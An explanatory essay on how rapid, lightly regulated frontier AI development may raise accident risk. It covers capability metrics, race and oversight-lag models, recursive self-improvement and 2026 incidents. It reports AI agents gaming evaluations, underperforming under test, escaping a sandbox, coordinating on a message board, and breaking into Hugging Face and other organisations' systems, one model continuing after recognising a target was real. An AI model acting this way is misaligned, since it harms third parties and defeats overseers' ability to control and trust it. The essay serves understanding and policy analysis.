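# How fast, unregulated AI development raises the risk of an AGI accident, and the rules proposed to prevent one

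## What an AGI accident is and where in development it can happen

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. An AGI accident is serious harm from such a system, or from one close to it, that neither its developer nor its user intended. AI agents are models that use software tools and act over many steps without supervision. An agent could cause an accident by deleting a bank's records when it was asked to organize them. A more serious accident would be one in which people could no longer stop the system.

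A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. Many researchers and officials, and some heads of these companies, argue that capabilities are growing faster than developers can test them or governments can regulate them, which makes an accident more likely. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the leading models now solve multistep problems unaided, and some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Some critics of the alarm, whose case appears in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), take these abilities seriously but doubt that they will soon grow out of control.

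### Where the line for AGI falls

There is no agreed threshold for AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) grades systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could meet that standard but not OpenAI's, because doing a job takes more than doing well at separate tasks. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, does not use the term and covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, whatever their capabilities.

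Everyday use of the term AGI is looser still. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes AGI as a hypothetical level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. Forecasters have largely moved to narrower milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi discusses a system that can fully automate AI research and one that can do every digital task.

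A model could do great damage without meeting any definition of AGI, for example if it were excellent at breaking into computers but had poor judgment. That is one reason writers on regulation usually refer to frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The definition includes "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes have to start before anyone knows what a model can do.

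### Accident, misuse and competition

Anderljung and colleagues divided severe harms into those from misuse, where someone uses AI to cause harm deliberately, and those from accidents, where nobody intends the harm. Competition between companies or states can also cause harm when each responds sensibly to its rivals but the combined result is bad for all of them. For example, two armies might each hand decisions to faster and faster machines because the other has done so, and end up in a war that neither chose, even though every machine worked as designed.

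Real cases will not always fit neatly into one category. For example, a company might cut a month of testing because a rival is about to launch, and so miss a flaw. A criminal then uses the company's agent to break into one hospital, and the flaw lets the agent spread to a hundred more. The first break-in is misuse, the spread is an accident that neither the criminal nor the company intended, and competition contributed by shortening the testing. The distinction still matters to legislators because the remedies differ. Screening customers might have stopped the criminal but would not have fixed the flaw, and no company can remove competitive pressure on its own.

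Loss of control is the most serious kind of accident. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside effective control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. People can end an ordinary technical failure by switching the system off, but they can't rely on that after a loss of control.

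Huang and colleagues trace the risk to three conditions: objectives that diverge from what people intended, the ability to act on them harmfully, and the ability to carry on despite monitoring. They score each condition from a model's behaviour and multiply the scores, so a near-zero score on any one condition makes the overall score low. They also point out that nobody can fully observe a loss of control until it has happened, and by then it may be too late to reverse it.

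### From pretraining to release

Developers begin building a frontier model with pretraining. They train a neural network on a very large body of text and code, adjusting it until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. They do not choose which abilities the model gains. Anderljung and colleagues described an "unexpected capabilities problem," in which dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, both during development and after release. A network that only predicts text can do little harm by itself. The main risk at this stage is that the developer does not know what the model can do.

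AI agents that help train models are a newer source of error. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the success rate of the company's agents without human help at 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them. If an agent overlooks a fault in a run, the fault may carry over into the finished model.

Outsiders would probably not hear of any of this. The Berkeley nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to the Indian Express, METR's report listed three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that Anthropic had finished training between July and October.

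Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer gives the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it towards whatever scored well. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. But the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, so training also strengthens any trick that earns a good score without doing the task. Mother Jones reports that frontier models have shown a tendency to prioritize scoring well on evaluations over their designers' wishes. The model also begins to run code and use tools at this stage. If the isolated computing environment it runs in has a security flaw, a training error can affect other people's machines, and their owners may be the only outsiders who find out.

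Testing is meant to catch such problems, but testers can miss an ability if their tasks are too easy to reveal it or if the model behaves differently under test. Huang and colleagues list recognising the situation and deliberately underperforming among the behaviours that defeat monitoring. Testing can also cause an accident, because measuring how well a model hacks requires having it hack. OpenAI's agents were being tested this way in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

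Outsiders mostly learn only what a company chooses to show them about its tests. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, and METR (2026) reviewed the part on AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's criticisms included the sample size and framing of a staff survey that the argument relied on.

Internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model, often begins well before release, and some models are never released. Internal deployment deserves more attention than it gets, because the model works on the company's code, including the code for training its successors. A flaw in one model could therefore carry over to the next. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The process is called full recursive self-improvement when no human takes part.

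People still direct the agents, but the agents already do a large volume of work. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile came to $23,000. Probably no one could closely read everything the heaviest users' agents produce.

Outsiders see almost nothing of this stage without an invitation. The nonprofit METR had weeks of access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. Competition thus affects accident risk in a second way, by giving companies a reason to withhold the evidence that others would need to judge that risk.

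After release, the stage the public knows, an error that was rare in testing turns up daily once millions of people use the model. Users may also find abilities that the developer missed, and Anderljung and colleagues added that new techniques can raise a model's abilities after release. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. Outside scrutiny is strongest at this last stage, because customers, researchers and journalists can all examine a released model, but a serious accident could happen as early as reinforcement learning.

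### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. It describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. The agent's chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length,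 GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

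*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the last estimate is 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails to make an estimate, and it was running out of them. Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

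The doublings were also not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but is no reason to discount the growth since.

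A second measure, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, according to the research group's data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At that rate, the time horizon would double about every 4.3 months. This fits METR's later measurements but confirms them only weakly, because the rule is based on models that METR had measured.

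Two newer sets of results, from November 2026, differ on how much AI progress has sped up. METR studied Anthropic using the company's own version of the Epoch index. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the study as finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that the use of AI in research probably explained most of the gain. It also cautioned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. The evidence for a doubling at Anthropic is largely secret, and it does not establish that the rate of progress has doubled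 across the industry.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but results were much weaker on work that required judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

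AI agents perform worse on real work than benchmarks suggest, though they are improving. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Naam calculates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long inside OpenAI and 9 minutes long inside Google. Benchmark-based estimates put that length at several hours.

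Naam's figures are a good reason to distrust forecasts that use benchmark scores to predict when superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, will arrive. They are less reassuring about accidents, because AI has improved fastest on tasks like hacking, where a computer can check whether the attempt succeeded. An agent with strong hacking skills and poor judgment could plausibly cause an accident.

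### What "unregulated" means

In the United States, no federal law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model, whereas a new medicine needs federal approval before it goes on sale. "Unregulated" refers to this lack of a federal permission requirement. Ordinary law on computer crime and negligence still applies to AI companies, and several states have passed AI laws of their own.

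In September 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal and external safety audits. AP reports that in early December, federal safety standards, mandatory incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation were still proposals in Congress. A company can therefore finish a model, use it to work on its own code and begin training the next one without federal approval.

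## How speed and missing rules raise the chance of an accident

Even a company that needs no approval to train a model has reason to be careful, because a serious accident could ruin it. There are five separate explanations of why speed and missing rules could still make an accident more likely, and a reader can accept some without accepting all. Competition can make cutting precautions profitable. Testing and lawmaking can take longer than AI takes to change. AI that helps build AI could leave even less time for them. People may discover some harms only when it is too late to undo them. And organisations under deadline can get used to warning signs.

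### Racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

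A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The paper argues that real developers were close to this position, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

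s = μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and s = 1 otherwise

With three teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, meaning that capability can vary by twice as much as safety, each team chooses s = 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three. All three would prefer that every team be completely safe, because each would still win a third of the time and its expected payoff would rise from 0.22 to 0.33. But none can count on the others to do this. If two teams were completely safe, the third could give up one percentage point of safety, gain half a point of expected payoff from winning more often, and lose only a third of a point to the added risk. The basic case for a common rule is that it could leave every team better off, which no team can achieve alone.

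The outcome also depends on what the teams know. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, because a leader with a rival close behind cannot afford many precautions. With μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | Capabilities unknown to all | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
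|---|---|---|---|
| 3 teams, e = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

More teams, more enmity and, less obviously, more information raise the risk in every column. But if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can lower the risk slightly, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Publishing everyone's capability can also be safer than letting each team know only its own, if capability matters little and enmity is low. The risk from more information is a reason to distinguish between reports to a regulator and reports to the public, since only public reports tell rivals how close they are.

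The percentages themselves mean little because the model has one race, one winner and one choice of safety level, whereas real companies release a series of systems and can learn from each other's mistakes. The model's most doubtful assumption is that every precaution slows a company down. Customers may prefer a reliable product, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's strategy as getting companies to compete on safety. Even so, Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom.

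Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites a precedent from aviation, in which Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, leading to deaths. One case can't show how often competition has this effect, but it does show that the prospect of a ruinous accident won't always keep a company careful.

### Oversight that lags behind

Even a company with no rivals needs time to test a model, and a legislature needs far longer to write a law. If capability doubles every D months, then during a delay of L months it grows by a factor of

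2^(L/D)

If AI capability doubles every 4 months, the newest systems at the end of a 3-month safety review are 1.7 times as capable as those at the start. Passing a law and bringing it into force might take 24 months, and by then the newest systems are 64 times as capable. If capability doubles every 7 months, the figures are 1.3 and 11.

The doubling time therefore matters much more to a legislator than to a tester. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the recent doubling time at about three months rather than four. That would raise the factor for a 3-month review from 1.7 to 2, and the factor for a 24-month law from 64 to 256. A law that lists the dangerous abilities of today's models could be badly out of date by the time it takes effect, even if a regulator can keep its tests roughly current.

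The doubling times are for METR's time horizon, so a factor of 64 means that AI can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person 64 times as long, such as 16 hours instead of 15 minutes. That factor doesn't measure danger, because the horizon leaves out what the AI has access to, whether it tends to ignore instructions and whether people can stop it. An agent with a two-hour horizon and the passwords to a power company's control system may be more dangerous than one with a 16-hour horizon on a computer with no network connection. A longer horizon might make only one of Huang and colleagues' three conditions for a loss of control more likely to be met.

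Risk can also jump even when the horizon grows smoothly. A model that can carry out nine of the ten stages of a cyberattack may do little damage on its own, so a small improvement at the tenth stage could matter more than several earlier doublings of the horizon.

The calculation also leaves out any progress by the people responsible for safety. Chan and colleagues expect that in cybersecurity, defenders could use the same AI systems to keep pace with attackers, although slow organisational procedures may hold them back. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but defenders would be at a disadvantage because a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Protection is likely to lag most where it depends on factories, trained staff or legislation.

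Slower development helps only if someone uses the extra time to make AI safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a developer should divide its computing power, and separates the danger that builds up each month a capable system is in use from the danger of each new gain in capability. In this model, slower development adds to the monthly danger, because the same gains take more months, and doesn't by itself reduce the danger of each gain. The benefit comes from safety research done in the meantime. Amodei similarly thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He believes researchers can learn much more from today's models.

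### AI that speeds up AI research

The lag formula assumes a fixed doubling time. Recursive self-improvement could shorten it, so a testing schedule that works one year could fail the next.

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each better generation of AI acts as a larger research workforce, which then builds the next generation. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Axios covered the paper in Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (28 September 2026). The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two companies that are working to automate AI research.

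An automated workforce running on OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level models cost no more to run than today's. The paper estimates that these computers can generate about 10^13 tokens, or pieces of words, a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on work that would take a human researcher one day.

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because good ideas get harder to find. Using A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour, Chan and colleagues assume that

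dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour helps. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

Estimates from three subfields of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its present pace after about 17 months, and a year's worth of today's progress then takes five weeks. This would severely affect testing, because A would grow about 1.6-fold during a 3-month review at the start of this period and at least a hundredfold during one at the end.

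There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1, at which progress would gradually slow down. The data also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, so some gains that researchers attribute to better ideas may have depended on more hardware. The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research, which it does not yet do. The paper lists other obstacles, including a shortage of data, tasks that are hard to automate and training runs that can take three months or more. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an explosion.

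Two mathematical papers examine how much the time needed for each round of improvement would limit the loop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that capability cannot shoot up to infinity unless the time for one trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves that with a fixed delay before each improvement comes into use, capability stays finite at every date, though it eventually grows faster than exponentially if r is above 1. These results rule out the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion, but safety testers could still fall hopelessly behind a system whose capability remains finite.

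Whether the loop can already sustain itself is a separate question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if companies added no more staff or computing power. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

(algorithmic progress from research effort) × (research effort from AI capability) × (AI capability from algorithmic progress) > 1

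Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Measuring capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the paper puts the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. The second would then have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

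Nobody has measured that number properly. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points by which the company's models had improved since February 2025 and got about 9% per point, though they think the fourfold figure is probably too high. On this evidence, the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026.

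The 9% is an average, though, and the true value is probably rising, according to the paper. If the first eight points had added only 2% each, the last eight would have needed to add about 17% each, which is around the threshold, to produce a fourfold gain. A company could cross the threshold without outsiders noticing, because they would need to know how it divides its research spending, and companies publish very little about that.

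Cunningham and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, which they also cite, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But they note that AI agents may use up the easy improvements quickly and then get stuck. The agents may also get much better at tasks a computer can check without getting better at choosing what to research, so that progress comes in spurts.

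METR found that Anthropic's index scores had recently risen almost twice as fast as before, which is consistent with a feedback loop. But the company may also have added staff and computing power, so the finding doesn't show that the loop is self-sustaining.

Forecasts differ widely. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found in a simple simulation that fully automating software research, plus 5% automation elsewhere, leads to explosive growth within six years. In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while the median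 forecaster with a strong track record gave 8%. The survey predates most of the evidence above, so the same people might give higher estimates now.

A six-month spurt in progress would be enough to make models too capable for a test designed for weaker ones, so an accident does not require a full intelligence explosion. Automating research could also lead to an accident even if r were below 1 and progress were slowing. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they lose both the opportunity and the skill to find faults in it, and that a misaligned system could corrupt the training of its successors.

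### Harm that people cannot undo

People usually deal with a new technology with uncertain effects by trying it and correcting mistakes as they appear, which works badly if some of the mistakes are permanent.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled how quickly different sectors of an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI while society is still learning about its risks. They found that adoption should be gradual and that, if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, sectors should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. This seems counterintuitive because faster growth also brings larger benefits.

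In a much simpler two-year example, an AI system is worth 1 to society this year and G next year. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, and everyone will know by next year whether it is. If it is dangerous and firms have already built it into their operations, they cannot remove it, and it does damage worth 5 × G.

Waiting a year gives up this year's benefit of 1 and avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 × G, or G/2. If the system proves safe, society gets next year's benefit either way. Society should therefore adopt the system now if G is below 2 and wait if G is above 2. If the system's productivity grows by half, adopting now is better by 0.25. If it triples, waiting is better by 0.5. Faster growth favours waiting because it increases the possible loss from adopting early but not the benefit given up by waiting.

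The example also shows why firms might not choose to wait. A firm that expects to pay only a fifth of the damage has an expected loss of G/10, so it would adopt the system immediately even if productivity were about to triple. In the full model, too, Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms make inefficient adoption decisions when they do not bear all the damage. They also find that a single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes their preferred combination as a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

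The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the damage in the example stayed at 5 no matter how productive the system became, growth would no longer affect the decision. If firms could switch the system off, there would be little reason to wait. If the danger showed up only in use, society would learn nothing by waiting. Gan cites a model by another economist, Joshua Gans, in which people learn from adoption itself, which generally favours faster adoption. Gan also cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who show that faster technological progress can lower total risk if staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous.

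For AI, the assumption about learning is the hardest to judge, because some flaws appear only after release. A cautious release to a small group might reveal some of them while limiting the damage. The model is also about adoption, and an accident during training or testing would happen before that. Its logic applies to such accidents only if internal deployment counts as adoption, which seems reasonable when an AI system is rewriting its developer's own code.

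### Organisations under deadline

Developers may also fail to see the risks they are taking. The sociologist Charles Perrow offered one explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called some accidents "normal" because they follow from how a system works rather than from one person's carelessness.

Perrow thought such accidents likely in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. Small failures can then combine into a large one. Adding safety devices may not prevent this, because each device also adds new interactions.

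A company that runs thousands of AI agents on shared code plausibly has both properties. For example, one agent might shorten a test script to save time. Another uses the script to check a monitoring tool, and a third installs the tool overnight. Each change looks harmless, but by morning the company's monitoring has a gap that no person has had time to notice. Faster agents and shorter deadlines tighten the coupling.

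Critics of Perrow object that complexity and coupling are hard to measure, so people can easily find them after an accident but can't easily use them to predict one. Researchers on "high-reliability organisations," including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, found that aircraft carriers and air traffic control had remarkably few accidents despite being complex and tightly coupled. They credited constant training, backup systems and a culture in which junior staff could stop an operation. That is encouraging for AI companies, but those organisations had years to practise with equipment that changed slowly. An AI company that replaces its most important system every few months would find it hard to gain the same experience.

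In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, described how organisations come to tolerate warning signs. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after seals in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but because those flights had returned safely, NASA and its contractor gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but managers decided to go ahead.

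A run of safe outcomes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle programme's 25th flight ended in the Challenger disaster. If every flight had carried a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 62% chance that the first 24 all ended safely. Similarly, a developer might see its agents cheat on tests, release the model anyway and find that nothing terrible happens. After several releases, staff may stop regarding the cheating as a warning. A deadline adds to the temptation to dismiss the problem, because declaring it acceptable is much quicker than fixing it.

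Missing rules add to the risk because nobody outside the company has the authority to refuse a launch. But a regulator can also get used to warning signs, as NASA did even though it is a government agency. An outside reviewer would probably need protection from pressure to meet the launch schedule, as well as the authority to refuse a launch.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

The best-known opposing view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and by "normal" they mean that its effects, though important, will probably arrive over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it are separate stages. Adoption takes longest, because organisations have to change how they work and fields such as medicine are cautious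 about new tools.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a sixty-four-fold gain on a benchmark will bring a smaller change in the world, and regulators will have longer than the lag calculation suggests. They also doubt that competition generally destroys safety. They argue that in the self-driving car industry, companies with poor safety records fell behind more careful ones. They want policy to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, through measures such as better software security. They oppose restricting AI development to a few trusted companies because the restrictions would be hard to enforce and depending on so few companies would make any single failure more damaging.

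Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI much faster than this account implied. It matters more for accident risk that AI companies can start using their systems for AI research almost immediately, as Chan and colleagues point out, without waiting for hospitals or banks to change how they work. Accidents can also happen before anyone adopts a system, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

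Cunningham and colleagues suggest how both sides could be partly right. AI might improve very quickly at tasks that a computer can check and slowly at the broader abilities that most economic value depends on. The economy would then look normal for years while AI systems became exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Chan and colleagues also accept part of the normal-technology case. They say that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up other technologies, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory compliance take time.

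Slow adoption protects against some kinds of accident more than others. If an AI system can cause harm only after a hospital or power company has installed it, slow adoption gives people time to find problems, and spending on resilience may do more good than limiting development. Slow adoption gives much less protection against an accident that begins at a developer and spreads over the internet. Better software security would help there too, but other organisations would have to install it before the accident, and many are slow to adopt new technology.

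## What the incidents of 2026 show

Between April and July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of several outside organisations. Nobody at either company intended the break-ins, so they were accidents, though much smaller than the ones that most worry researchers. Both companies have published accounts, and the Australian government has released its correspondence about one case. These documents make it possible to examine whether speed and missing rules were to blame.

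### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to reach the internet and share their discoveries, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

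The agents were trying to cheat on the test and guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions. Most had already cheated to get the hidden text, but some had read that the scoring program checked how an agent found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI reported that its own customers lost no data.

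The trouble had started two months earlier, during reinforcement learning. On 12 May an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in a shared internal system, asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and the system became a message board. By 26 May agents were getting onto the internet and using Hugging Face credentials whose owners had accidentally exposed them. An OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, and they advised that the test could continue.

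A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the shared system. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, fixed the faults it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The research model driving most of the activity had trained while the earlier message board was open, and a habit that began in training carried over into testing.

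Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility almost by chance, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI blames both model behaviour and missing safeguards. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. Agents rarely gave up, and they adopted goals from each other. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers, but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI already had software that searches a model's written reasoning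 for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining part of the episode, as reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary of the work, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents were on the message board. The agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

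### Anthropic's models and three organisations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest of these break-ins happened in April.

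All six runs used test environments from a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access. Claude was looking for a target to attack, found real ones, and mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

The three models involved behaved differently when they came across signs that a target was real:

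| Model | What it did | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that the internet might be real, then wrongly concluded that it was simulated | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour |
| An unreleased research model | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real | Broke into one company's application |

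Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It concluded that the setting was artificial, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A model can apparently identify an action as wrong and still take it because it has mistaken a real setting for an artificial one.

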